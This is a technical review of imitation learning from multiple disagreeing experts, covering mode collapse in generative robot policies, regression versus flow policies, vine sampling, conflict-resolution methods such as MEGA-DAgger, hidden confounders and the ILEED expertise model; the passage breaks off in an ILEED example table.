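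They tested the limit on simulated navigation tasks in which a policy plans a whole path around obstacles from one image. The task Circle has two routes and a C of 0.459, which gives a limit of 1.25. The policy succeeded 96.5% of the time at β = 0.01, 90.1% at 0.1, 17.4% at 0.31 and never at 0.62 or above. In Sequential, which has four routes, the limit was 0.365, but success fell from 93.8% at β = 0.01 to 72.8% at 0.02 and to zero at 0.04, about a ninth of the limit. A β below the limit is therefore necessary, but the policy can still fail well below it.

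ACT uses β = 10 by default, which is expected to produce policies with a single mode. The thresholds from the navigation tasks don't carry over directly, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. But anyone training such a policy on several experts can monitor D. If D settles below b, the policy has already lost the modes.

With a weak penalty, on the other hand, the prior may supply codes that the decoder cannot use. One remedy is to compare the codes of a whole batch of demonstrations with the prior, instead of comparing each demonstration's codes separately. This lets different modes occupy different regions, as long as the prior covers all of them. In Push-T with camera images, a policy trained this way scored 0.0004 with a fixed prior. It scored 0.44 with a learned prior, and 0.75 when training also matched the codes to their observations.

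### Why a smooth map cannot cover many separated modes

Flow and diffusion policies have no such code, but they have to map a continuous range of noise to actions that lie far apart. The car, for example, hits the obstacle when it steers less than 15 degrees to either side. A continuous map from one random number to a steering angle can't jump from −15 to +15, so some noise values must lead to angles in between. These noise values fill an interval at least 30/L wide, where L is the map's Lipschitz constant, the most that the steering angle can change, in degrees, per unit of noise.

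If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and the map is symmetric between left and right, that interval is centered on zero, where draws are most likely. At least 55% of draws then hit the obstacle with L = 20, at least 29% with L = 40, and at least 3% with L = 400, so the map must be very steep to keep nearly all draws on the two good sides.

Datres and colleagues prove a general version for noise with any number of dimensions. Let N be the number of modes that each receive more than a share τ of the draws, Δ the smallest distance between two modes, and B the share of draws that land outside every mode. Then

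L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. For τ = 1%, the last factor is 0.0267. A policy that covers two modes and wastes at most 1% of its draws needs an L of at least 1.3 times Δ. With 16 modes it needs at least 20 times Δ. Developers often limit L to make training more stable, which pushes the policy toward fewer modes or more wasted draws.

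Their four navigation tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations, fit this pattern. A regression policy failed every time on all four because it drove along the average of the routes. The table gives the results for a flow policy. The steepness is an estimate of L divided by the distance between modes.

| Task | Routes | Steepness | Routes found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 100% | 94% |
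| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 100% | 91% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 99% | 49% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 98% | 44% |

With 16 routes, the flow policy found almost all of them but failed on more than half of its attempts. When the researchers gradually changed the noise from a value that produced one route to a value that produced another, about half of the values in between gave an invalid path. The results from four tasks don't prove that the low steepness caused the failures, because the tasks with 16 routes were also harder in other ways. The other generative policies did similarly badly on those tasks, with success rates between 34% and 52%.

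The team also used a surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a marked spot without touching the spot. The training data had 45 demonstrations for each side. The regression policy grasped the marked spot in all 20 trials. A flow policy succeeded in 19 of 20 and used both sides equally often. One latent-code policy had collapsed to a single side during training but still succeeded in 17 of 20, which is too close to 19 to show which policy is better. A policy had to avoid averaging the two sides to succeed in this task, but it didn't have to keep both options. Keeping both would help if, say, another instrument blocked one side.

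### Regression with the same network

Papers that introduced diffusion and flow policies for robots often credited the policies' success to how they handle several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that the comparisons in which these policies beat regression policies were unfair, because the generative policies also had more modern networks. To separate the two effects, they trained the same networks as both generative and regression policies. For regression, they fixed the noise and time inputs of a flow network at zero and trained it to output the action directly.

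This comparison covered 28 common benchmarks. Some gave the policy exact object positions and others camera images or 3D scans, and one set used a large pretrained model that follows written instructions. The flow policy beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, which all require high precision. In Tool-Hang, for example, a robot arm has to insert one part into another. The difference was small on Push-T, which researchers had often described as multimodal. The choice of network mattered much more than the choice between flow and regression.

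Pan and colleagues also looked for modes directly in three further tests. For the first, they picked situations where more than one action seemed reasonable. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the T's axis of symmetry, where going left and going right are equally good. In Kitchen, where a robot arm does several chores in varying order, they used the start of the task, when the arm could begin with any chore. When they drew many actions from the flow policy in each situation, the actions formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

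They then replaced the flow policy's random draw with the mean of 64 draws. The success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Tool-Hang. The mean should have failed if the draws had fallen into two separate modes.

The last test removed conflict from the training data. A trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero performed the task many times to produce a new dataset with only one action for each observation. On the original human data, the flow policies had an average success rate of 0.78 and the regression policies 0.58. On the new data, the rates were 0.72 and 0.64. Flow still did better, so conflict can't explain its whole advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so conflicting actions may explain part of it. How much is hard to say, because the new data also lacked the pauses and random errors of human operators.

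The mean-action test examines only the policy, so it can miss disagreement among the experts. If a policy has memorized one action for each observation, the mean of its draws is that action, however much the experts disagreed. Pan and colleagues think that something like this happens because the data are so sparse. Placing just two points along each of d dimensions takes 2ᵈ points. A state in Push-T has 24 dimensions, which would take about 17 million points, whereas the standard dataset contains 206 demonstrations. Recordings of two experts who would act differently in the same state are almost never close enough together to show the difference.

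With such data, a regression policy can fit the drivers on both sides of the obstacle. It steers left for the images at which one driver went left, steers right for slightly different images, and changes its steering sharply in between. In Kitchen, regression and flow policies completed the chores in a similar variety of orders over 1,000 runs each. Small differences in what the robot observed were enough to change the order, even though the regression policy has no randomness.

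### A two-step policy that never learns the distribution

To find out what does help on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues reduced the flow policy to a minimal version with two steps. One network π makes both. It takes the observation o, a draft action and a time, and training minimizes the sum of two squared errors:

E‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + E‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

The first loss term trains the network to predict the action from the observation alone, and the second trains it to recover the action from a slightly noisy version. To choose an action, the policy makes an initial prediction, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds the result back into the network for correction. This involves no randomness and takes two passes through the network, compared with nine for the paper's flow policy.

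The two-step policy matched the flow policy almost everywhere. On the hardest part of LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with written instructions, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. The policy needed both the second step and the noise in training. A single step trained with noise did no better than regression, and two steps trained without noise did worse. The noise gives the correction step imperfect drafts, so it learns to repair them, much as recordings of a car recovering from mistakes teach a driving policy to return to its lane.

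All these policies predicted held-out expert actions about equally well. But after a small disturbance moved the robot away from the states in the data, the actions of the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to combinations of the experts' actions in neighboring states. Pan and colleagues call this manifold adherence and believe it explains the gains on precise tasks, where an error can ruin an insertion in one direction but hardly matter in another. They cannot yet explain why two noisy steps produce it.

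For the two drivers at the obstacle, an ideal version of this policy would always steer the way most drivers did, which neither averaging nor mixing does. Suppose 20 degrees left is coded as 1, 20 degrees right as −1, and 70% of the recordings go left. The first guess is the mean, 0.4, which becomes 0.36 after scaling. The correction step was trained on values around 0.9 for drivers who went left and around −0.9 for those who went right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A value of 0.36 is far more likely to come from the left-hand group, so the best correction is the full 20 degrees left. Ordinary regression would steer 8 degrees left and crash.

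The two-step policy would therefore select the more common side. At an exact 50/50 split, the first guess is 0, nothing breaks the tie, and the car drives into the obstacle. At 51/49, the ideal output is 18.5 degrees, which is enough to get past. In practice the result is less certain, because a first guess of 0.36 is more than five standard deviations from anything common in training, and a real network may respond badly to it.

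### Counting the modes in a dataset

Datres and colleagues developed a way to estimate how many modes a dataset contains. For a given state, they collect similar states from other demonstrations, at most one from each. They fit a smooth probability distribution to the actions that followed, adjust it for the small differences between the states, and count the peaks that hold at least 2.5% of the probability. On their own navigation tasks, their estimates were 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9 modes, almost exactly the true numbers.

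On five simulated robot benchmarks, it found averages of 1.00 to 1.23 modes per state, with the most in Kitchen. The surgical robot data, which was designed to contain two modes, gave 2.27 for sequences of 30 actions. The policies' results fit these counts. Regression failed completely on the surgical robot, but on LIBERO it succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 92.3% for flow. Regression also produced about 34 action chunks per second on average, compared with 6 for flow. But it did much worse than flow in Kitchen with camera images, where it finished an average of 0.53 of four chores by the end of training and flow finished 2.33.

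An estimate close to 1 does not prove that the experts agreed. An average over all states can hide a few where they chose different actions, and the actions taken there may determine whether the car crashes. The method also needs enough similar states to compare. When the researchers searched a smaller area around each state, the estimate for Kitchen dropped to exactly 1.000, perhaps because there were too few similar states to reveal another mode. The surgical robot's observations had only four numbers, so its 90 demonstrations probably lay much closer together.

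### Asking the expert again at the same observation

A more direct way to find hidden modes is to return to the same state and ask the expert for another action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this vine sampling, after an older technique from reinforcement learning. The expert performs the task as usual. At each step, with probability p, the program records k separate actions from the expert for that observation, resetting the simulation between them if necessary. Ordinary recording is the case k = 1.

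The first test used an artificial task with 16 numbers in each observation and four equally common modes. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of observation and action, divided into 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred. When trained on one action per observation, the diffusion policy reproduced a single mode at each training observation, and drawing 100 actions instead of 10 revealed hardly any others. With a hundred actions per observation, it spread its draws evenly over all four modes. Ten actions are often enough, since they have a 78% chance of including all four modes.

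Although repeated questions leave fewer distinct observations in a dataset of the same size, the policies trained with k = 10 and k = 100 still matched the expert better at new observations than the policy trained with k = 1. The difference shrank as the observations became less familiar. With 100,000 pairs, the k = 1 policy caught up. It no longer reproduced individual training actions and had learned the four modes from neighboring observations. A policy can thus learn modes from a large dataset that it would miss in a small one, even if no observation is repeated.

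The other experiment used a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. Its expert was a planning program that chose at random which box to grasp and how. Chew Chia and colleagues trained one policy on ten expert answers per observation and another on ordinary recordings, with 370,000 training samples each. They then drew ten actions from each policy, simulated them and executed the best. The policy trained on ten answers per observation succeeded more often and unloaded boxes faster. The other remained far behind even with 100 draws, because nearly all the drawn actions approached the same box in the same way. Adding random noise to its training data or inputs did not close the gap.

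The diversity mattered here because a later step chose among the options. The same would hold for a car that checks several maneuvers for collisions before committing to one. But the truck dataset took about 30 times as much computing time to collect, 55 seconds per episode instead of 1.8. The expert was also a single program that made random choices. The equivalent with several human experts would be to put each of them in the same simulated situation and record what they do, which would show directly where they conflict.

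### Driving without a route

*Diffusion-2BC* includes a driving test in which the modes are easy to name. An automatic controller drove 34 routes through a simulated town, and the learner received an overhead view of the road without the planned route. Similar images of a junction were therefore paired with left turns in some recordings and right turns in others. The actions conflict because the destination is hidden from the learner, not because there are several experts.

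The comparison included a regression policy, a diffusion policy and the hybrid that gives the paper its name. The hybrid is a diffusion policy whose image-processing layers also learn from a regression loss, through an extra output that predicts the controller's action directly and is used only during training. Each policy drove from the same starting point until it committed an infraction. At their best checkpoints, the regression policy drove an average of 124.9 simulator units, the plain diffusion policy 51.9 and the hybrid 304.7. The regression policy took exactly the same path every time, while the hybrid sometimes chose different roads.

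The ability to represent both turns was clearly not enough, since plain diffusion did worse than regression in the first town. In a second town, which none of the policies had seen in training, plain diffusion did better than regression (165.7 against 70.6), so the ranking of these two methods is unstable. The hybrid reached 384.0 there. Luck may account for part of the differences, because each method had only two training runs and the figures for the first town are each method's best result out of about 70 checkpoints.

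In a companion test, the learner could see the planned route, which removes the conflict at junctions. Regression completed 83% of the allotted driving time on average, while both diffusion policies completed all of it. Rival turns therefore can't explain the diffusion policies' advantage. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that generative policies gain mostly from something other than keeping modes apart.

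### Why more experts could change the result

On the standard benchmarks, a regression policy with a modern network is a reasonable first choice unless the task demands high precision. But these benchmarks are weak evidence about learning from many experts who disagree, because they contain so few observations where a disagreement is visible.

A regression policy may perform worse as its dataset grows. While recordings are sparse, it can copy one driver at each observation and switch steeply between them. If hundreds of drivers record the same junction, left and right turns will occur at nearly identical images. No single-valued function can fit both, so training with squared error leads to their mean. The diffusion policy of Chew Chia and colleagues responded to denser data by learning all four modes. A regression policy can't do this, so it might work well with three drivers and start to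 hit obstacles with three hundred, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Success rates also don't show how a policy uses each expert's actions. The surgical policy that always chose one side scored about as well as the one that used both. A developer with several experts would want to know how often the policy's action falls between theirs, which expert it follows, and whether it can still take the alternatives when its usual choice is blocked. Asking every expert to respond several times to the same sample of observations would provide the data for all three. For anyone who already has a generative policy, the mean-action test is an easier start. If executing the mean of many draws works as well as executing one draw, the policy is not relying on separate modes. The test needs repeating whenever new experts' data is added.

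## How can a learner find conflicts and replace them with the best action?

To select one action where experts disagree, a learner must find the disagreements in the recordings and then have a reason to prefer one of the conflicting actions. Early robot learning methods found the disagreements but treated all the conflicting actions as equally good. MEGA-DAgger, the simulated racing method, adds a score that ranks them.

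### Conflicts as regions of low confidence

Chernova and Veloso (2008) observed that a person with several equally good options often chooses among them arbitrarily and inconsistently. *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) describes a robot that acts by itself when its confidence is high and otherwise asks its teacher what to do. In front of an obstacle, where the teacher sometimes goes left and sometimes right, each answer adds to the conflict, so the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking.

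Chernova's algorithm looks for groups of low-confidence recordings. It links two recordings if they are closer than 1.5 times the dataset's average distance between nearest neighbors. If a linked group has more than three recordings and at least two different actions, the algorithm gives the group a temporary label such as "left or right" and retrains the policy. When the robot reaches that region, it picks one of the group's actions at random, in proportion to how often the teacher chose each. The algorithm restores the original labels after every update, so a group that formed by chance can dissolve as more data arrive.

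In the test, a Sony humanoid robot had to walk around a post by stepping forward, left or right. Chernova gave the algorithm 50 recorded walks in 20 different orders. Without the temporary labels, the policy became confident everywhere in 20% of cases and used 100 demonstrations on average. With them, it became confident everywhere in 90% of cases and used 67 demonstrations on average.

The result is policy mixing only where the teacher's actions conflict. This is safe only if all the conflicting actions are good, and Chernova points out that the robot cannot distinguish human error or sensor noise from a free choice between good actions.

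Valletta, Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2021), in *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation*, extended the approach to continuous actions and selected one of them. Their network outputs a predicted action f and a variance v for each observation. For a single action a, such as a steering angle, the loss is

(a − f)²/(2v) + ½ ln v

For a given f, the average loss is lowest when v equals the mean squared distance between f and the recorded actions. If one driver steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and another steers 20 degrees right, f is 0 and v is 400. If four drivers follow the same curve with independent errors of 4 degrees, v is 16.

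High variance can mean that the actions form separate clusters or that they are just widely scattered. The method therefore groups nearby high-variance recordings, fits a smooth distribution to the actions in each group, and finds the distribution's highest peak. It deletes every recording in the group whose action is too far from that peak, then retrains the network on the remaining recordings.

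In the experiments, a robot arm had to learn to move around one obstacle from ten demonstrations, and around two obstacles from eight. When trained on all the data, it succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with one obstacle and in none of 20 with two. Near the single obstacle, the averaged action was often so weak that the arm hardly moved. When trained on the data left after the deletions, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials of each task.

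This method keeps the most common action. That is harmless if all the options are good, as Valletta and colleagues assume, and it usually works when a minority of experts make mistakes, but it fails when one skilled driver disagrees with four poor ones. In *Uncertainty-based Interactive Machine Learning*, Valletta (2020) also tried measuring conflicts directly by comparing pairs of recordings with similar observations. This requires no trained network, but it doesn't show how much a conflict affects the policy, and neither measure shows which action is better.

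### How MEGA-DAgger selects an action

MEGA-DAgger, by Sun and colleagues, starts with an empty dataset and a random policy. In every round, each expert in turn watches one rollout, a run on the simulated track that ends when the learner's car overtakes its opponent or crashes. The learner drives, and the expert takes over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. Because only one expert watches each rollout, the experts never label the same moment, and a conflict between them appears only when two rollouts pass through similar situations.

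A filter then removes dangerous driving by the expert. At each step it calculates a barrier value h, which should be positive when the car is farther than a minimum distance α from the nearest obstacle and negative when it is closer. In the experiments α is 0.42. The safety score is

σₜ = hₜ₊₁ − (1 − γ)hₜ

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. While h is positive, the score turns negative if h shrinks by more than the fraction γ in one step. With γ = 0.1, for example, the car may use up a tenth of its remaining margin per step.

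When the score turns negative, the rollout ends. The filter also discards the previous 70 steps (0.7 seconds at 100 steps per second), because the mistake usually comes before the danger. Sun and colleagues tried discarding between 0 and 100 steps, and 70 worked best.

After each rollout, the method compares every new laser scan with all the scans in the dataset. Two scans o and o′ count as similar if their cosine similarity, o·o′/(‖o‖‖o′‖), is above 0.95. Every recording in a group of similar ones gets the score

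ω = normalized σ + normalized speed

The method normalizes a quantity to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range. It replaces every action in a group with the one that has the highest ω and leaves the scans unchanged. All the labels in the group then agree, so training with squared error no longer averages conflicting actions within it. Once every expert has had a turn, the learner trains on the whole dataset and the next round begins.

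### The sign in the barrier formula

Sun and colleagues print the barrier value as

h = (xₑ − xₚ)² − (yₑ − yₚ)² − α²

where (xₑ, yₑ) is the position of the learner's car and (xₚ, yₚ) is the position of the obstacle. The minus sign between the two squares should be a plus. By Pythagoras's theorem, h would then be the squared distance minus α², which is positive exactly when the car is farther away than α. With the minus sign, h depends on the direction of the obstacle. A car 1 meter away along the x axis gets 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, but a car 1 meter away along the y axis gets −1.18 and counts as unsafe.

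With the wrong sign, driving toward an obstacle can score higher than driving away from it. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the car is 1 meter from the obstacle along the y axis. With a plus sign, σ is 0.62 if the car moves out to 1.1 meters and 0.22 if it moves in to 0.9 meters. With a minus sign, moving out scores −0.80 and moving in scores −0.40, so moving in gets the higher score.

The minus sign is probably a misprint, although it appears in both the March 2023 and May 2024 versions of the paper. Beside a wall that runs along the x axis, the printed h would be negative at any distance. The filter would then discard nearly everything, yet in the experiments it kept 78% of the driving by the expert with the fewest errors.

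### Three similar recordings

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, each came up behind a slower car, and their laser scans are similar enough to form one group. The lowest and highest values in the table come from these three recordings.

| Expert | Steering | σ | Speed | Normalized σ | Normalized speed | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12° left | 0.6 | 5 m/s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 10° right | 0.3 | 7 m/s | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
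| C | 2° left | 0.2 | 6 m/s | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has the highest score, so all three recordings now have the label "10 degrees right". Averaging the actions would have given "1.3 degrees left", which is almost straight at the car ahead.

B wins only because safety and speed have equal weight. If safety counted double, A would have 2 points and B would have 1.5. Sun and colleagues note that users can choose other weights.

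The winner can also change because of a recording that had no chance of winning. If C had been driving at 3 m/s instead of 6, the speeds would range from 3 to 7. A's normalized speed would rise to 0.5 and its ω to 1.5, while B would stay at 1.25, so A would win. Taking the lowest and highest values from the whole dataset would make this rarer, but a single extreme recording could then shift the balance between safety and speed everywhere.

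Another weakness is that the score hardly accounts for future consequences. σ compares two consecutive steps, and the car's current speed depends largely on its earlier actions. An expert who is going too fast for the next bend can score well until the car is almost off the track. A value estimate would account for the later crash.

### Results on the racetrack

The experiments used F1TENTH, a platform for racing cars a tenth of full size. For the experts, Sun and colleagues made five faulty copies of a program that had won a 2022 race by keeping to one lane and switching to the other when an opponent was in the way. Each copy reversed its steering with probability 0.5 and had a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The original program drove the opponent's car.

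| Driver | Collisions | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-DAgger policy | 21.2% | 78.1% |
| Best expert | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of the five experts | 34.8% | 64.9% |
| Worst expert | 40.1% | 59.4% |

The results varied by only about 2 to 4 percentage points between the five trials, so the policy's lead over the best expert is unlikely to be due to chance. The experts often crashed in different places, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the learner combined the complementary strengths of all five experts.

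Most of MEGA-DAgger's improvement over HG-DAgger seems to come from the filter. Averaged over collisions and overtakes, MEGA-DAgger did about 45 points better than plain HG-DAgger, but only about 15 points better than HG-DAgger with the filter. In a separate test with one expert, the filter worked much better than deleting the same amount of data at random. When the expert always reversed its steering, the filter discarded 82% of its driving, but the learner still overtook in about 30% of runs because the reversed steering sometimes took the car past its opponent on the other side.

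The policy performed best after about 300 rollouts, or 60 rounds with five experts, then slowly got worse until training ended at 1,000 rollouts. Sun and colleagues suspect that bad data kept accumulating. A possible reason is that the conflict step in their pseudocode returns only the new recordings. If older recordings keep their labels, a better new action never replaces a worse old one. The paper's text, however, describes replacing the labels of all similar recordings. Whatever the cause, a developer has to test the policy regularly to know when to stop training, and some of those tests end in crashes.

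In the threshold study, 0.95 gave the best results. But the March 2023 version lists a threshold of 0.99 with an identical table of results, so it is unclear which threshold produced them. The later version adds a test in which a physical car overtook a slower opponent on a straight stretch. This shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but Sun and colleagues report no collision or overtaking rates for this test.

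### Complementary skill or fewer errors?

Selection can beat every expert just by removing random errors, even when no expert has a skill that the others lack. Suppose experts reverse their steering at random, so that each recording in a group has an independent 50% chance of showing the right steering. At least one of five recordings is then right with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%. If the score always identifies the right steering, selection finds it 97% of the time, whether the recordings come from five experts or from one expert who passed the spot five times.

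The experts' results complicate this explanation. Five copies of one program with the same error rate should crash equally often in the long run, yet their collision rates ranged from 29.1% to 40.1% and stayed fairly stable between trials. Perhaps each seed produced a similar sequence of reversals in every run, so that each expert kept making errors in the same places. More recordings from one expert would then repeat its errors, and recordings from the other four would really help. Even so, the experts would be complementary only because their random errors fell in different places. Human drivers are more likely to struggle in the same places, such as a difficult bend.

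Running the full method with one expert and with five, on equal amounts of data, could separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues instead compare MEGA-DAgger trained on five experts with HG-DAgger trained on one, so both the number of experts and the selection step change. Their discussion of the results is somewhat confusing because it describes plain HG-DAgger as failing to learn from multiple experts.

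The MEGA-DAgger experiments also didn't compare selection with explicit averaging or voting over the same five experts. Both are established ways to combine several labels for one state, according to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of how researchers construct and use experts. The threshold study is the closest comparison. At a threshold of 1, MEGA-DAgger overwrites no labels, so the network has to fit the conflicting ones as they are. The resulting policy did worse than the one trained at 0.95, which is some evidence for selection.

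Steering that reverses half the time is also close to the worst case for averaging. If half the labels are 10 degrees left and half are 10 degrees right, their mean is 0 and a vote has no clear winner. At this error rate, the filter removed 34% of the driving in the single-expert test. If all of that was reversed steering, the share of correct steering rose from 50% to 76% (50/66). A majority vote among five independent labels would then be right about 90% of the time, without a score to choose between them. The mean would still be only about half the intended angle. Voting might therefore have performed nearly as well as selection here, but nobody has tested it.

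The score also gives the learner information that isn't in the experts' actions. It rewards speed and distance from obstacles, and the tests count collisions and overtakes, which depend largely on the same two things. Sun and colleagues stress that they don't use the score as a training reward, but it plays much the same role because it determines which actions the learner copies. Their experiment shows that a learner can beat several unreliable experts when a developer can write a score that identifies their errors, but not that the learner can work out from the recordings alone which expert was right.

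### When the observations match but the states differ

Two recordings form a false conflict when their observations match but the states differ in a way that calls for different actions. Both experts may have been right, in which case overwriting either action adds an error to the data.

Sometimes the similarity measure is to blame. The learner's scans have 108 distances. Suppose the track is clear and every distance is 5 meters. Then another car appears 1 meter ahead and blocks six of the beams. The cosine similarity between the two scans is

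2,580 / (51.96 × 50.56) = 0.98

With a threshold of 0.95, an empty track and a car directly ahead count as the same situation, but a threshold of 0.99 would distinguish them. Real scans are less uniform, so the exact figure will vary. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so if one track is twice as wide as another and every distance doubles, the scans match perfectly.

No similarity measure can help if the observation lacks the relevant information. The MEGA-DAgger policy receives one scan at a time, without the car's speed or earlier scans. A car closing on its opponent at 7 m/s can have the same scan as a car falling behind at 3 m/s. The faster car has to steer around the opponent, while the slower one can carry on. Because ω rewards speed, the faster car's action may well overwrite the slower car's.

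Selection by score tends to favor the recording made under the luckiest hidden conditions. In the earlier example, an expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Suppose a pedestrian is there on one day in ten. On the other nine days, the expert drives past at 50 km/h and scores well for both speed and safety. On the tenth day, the expert stops close to the pedestrian and scores badly on both. Selection then removes the braking label, which was the only evidence of the danger, from the dataset.

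Averaging the target speeds gives 45 km/h, which is hardly safer. Policy mixing stops on one day in ten, but not necessarily on the day when it needs to. A careful driver who couldn't see behind the van might pass at 20 km/h. No recording shows this, because the expert never needed to do it.

Sometimes no policy lets the learner do well. Suppose the correct action is left half the time and right half the time, and only the expert can see which. A learner that goes left with probability p is correct with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the expert hears car horns but the learner has only visual data. In one version, the learner can still imitate the expert perfectly from what it sees, but in the other, the expert scores 1 and every policy available to the learner scores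 0.5.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) presents a test that distinguishes such cases. It determines whether imitation is possible from a causal diagram, which shows how the variables influence one another and which of them the learner observes. Even if the test finds that imitation is not possible from the diagram alone, details of the recorded data may make it possible in a particular case. But whoever draws the diagram must already suspect that a variable is hidden.

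The hidden conditions may also change after training. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if the reward depends on a hidden variable whose distribution has changed, the recordings can't determine the right policy, and the errors may be catastrophic. For example, a learner trained where few pedestrians stand behind vans can't detect that it is now driving past a school. With access to the reward, a learner can still reach the best policy.

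Memory helps if the hidden variable stays the same long enough for the learner to infer it. For example, a learner can infer tire grip from the first few corners. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner that uses its whole history can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the hidden variable and early mistakes are recoverable. The learner has to practice by itself, as in DAgger, because cloning from recordings works less well. An expert who just braked probably had a reason to, so the expert's past action helps predict the next one, but the learner's own past braking doesn't provide that information.

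The theorem assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout a run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* also allows it to change during a run. The pedestrian behind the van is an example, since remembering the last van doesn't reveal who is behind the next one.

In *End2Race*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an F1TENTH racing policy a memory and the car's current speed. During training, they hid the speed 10% of the time to keep the network from simply copying it. They used a single rule-based expert, leaving out the runs in which the expert crashed. The policy crashed in 5.8% of 2,400 test scenarios and overtook in 59.2%. Qiao and colleagues compare this crash rate with MEGA-DAgger's 21.2%, but the tracks and time limits were different, and MEGA-DAgger's experts were faulty by design. On the training track, their expert crashed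 in 28 of 600 scenarios and the policy in 25. With a competent expert and a fuller observation, the policy could match its expert without any step for resolving conflicts.

A developer can use a simulator to check for false conflicts before overwriting a label. The simulator restores the exact state in which an expert took the lower-scoring action, applies the higher-scoring action instead, and lets the same expert continue driving. If the new run ends worse than the original, the two situations were different and the original label should stay.

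## How can a learner tell which expert to trust, and where?

MEGA-DAgger could rank conflicting actions because its developers wrote a score for safety and speed. Without such a score, a learner may not be able to tell whether a rare action is a mistake or the only correct choice.

A learner's inference about which expert is right depends on whether it assumes that the experts err independently. Suppose nine drivers keep their speed at a junction and a tenth slows down, and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If keeping speed is right, the probability of these ten actions is 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If slowing down is right, it is 0.1⁹ × 0.9, which is about 43 million times smaller. But if a parked truck blocked the view of all nine, they are right or wrong together and count as one driver. Both probabilities are then 0.9 × 0.1, so the recordings don't help the learner choose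 between the two actions.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

More recordings don't remove this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a goal R and a planner p, which turns goals into actions. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. For example, a driver who stops at red lights may want to avoid crashes and choose actions that prevent them, or may want to crash but always choose actions that prevent it. If −p is the planner that does for any goal what p does for the opposite goal, then −p with the goal −R produces the same actions as p with the goal R.

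Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. An even simpler explanation is that the person wanted to do exactly what they did, which leaves no room for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add an assumption that can't be derived from the observations. Their proof concerns one person's goals, but the same problem arises with several experts, since each expert's actions can be explained in the same ways.

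### Estimating skill for each expert and state

ILEED, the method of Beliaev and colleagues, adds the assumption that experts' errors are random, and needs only a record of who gave which demonstration. A network f turns each state into a short list of numbers, called the state embedding, which describes the skills that the state requires. Each expert i has a list of the same length, ωᵢ, which describes how good that expert is at each skill. The expertise of expert i in state s is

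ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. As in the simpler version with a single ρ, the expert follows the best policy π with this probability and otherwise picks at random among the |A| available actions:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/|A|

For continuous actions, π is a mixture of bell curves, and ILEED divides their variance by ρᵢ(s), so a weaker expert's actions spread more widely around the same centers.

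Training fits π, f and every ωᵢ together by minimizing the average of −ln πᵢ(a | s) over the recordings. If every expertise value were 1, this would be ordinary behavioral cloning.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two experts. The table lists the probabilities of the three actions in order.

| State | Embedding | Best policy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Behavioral cloning |
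|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

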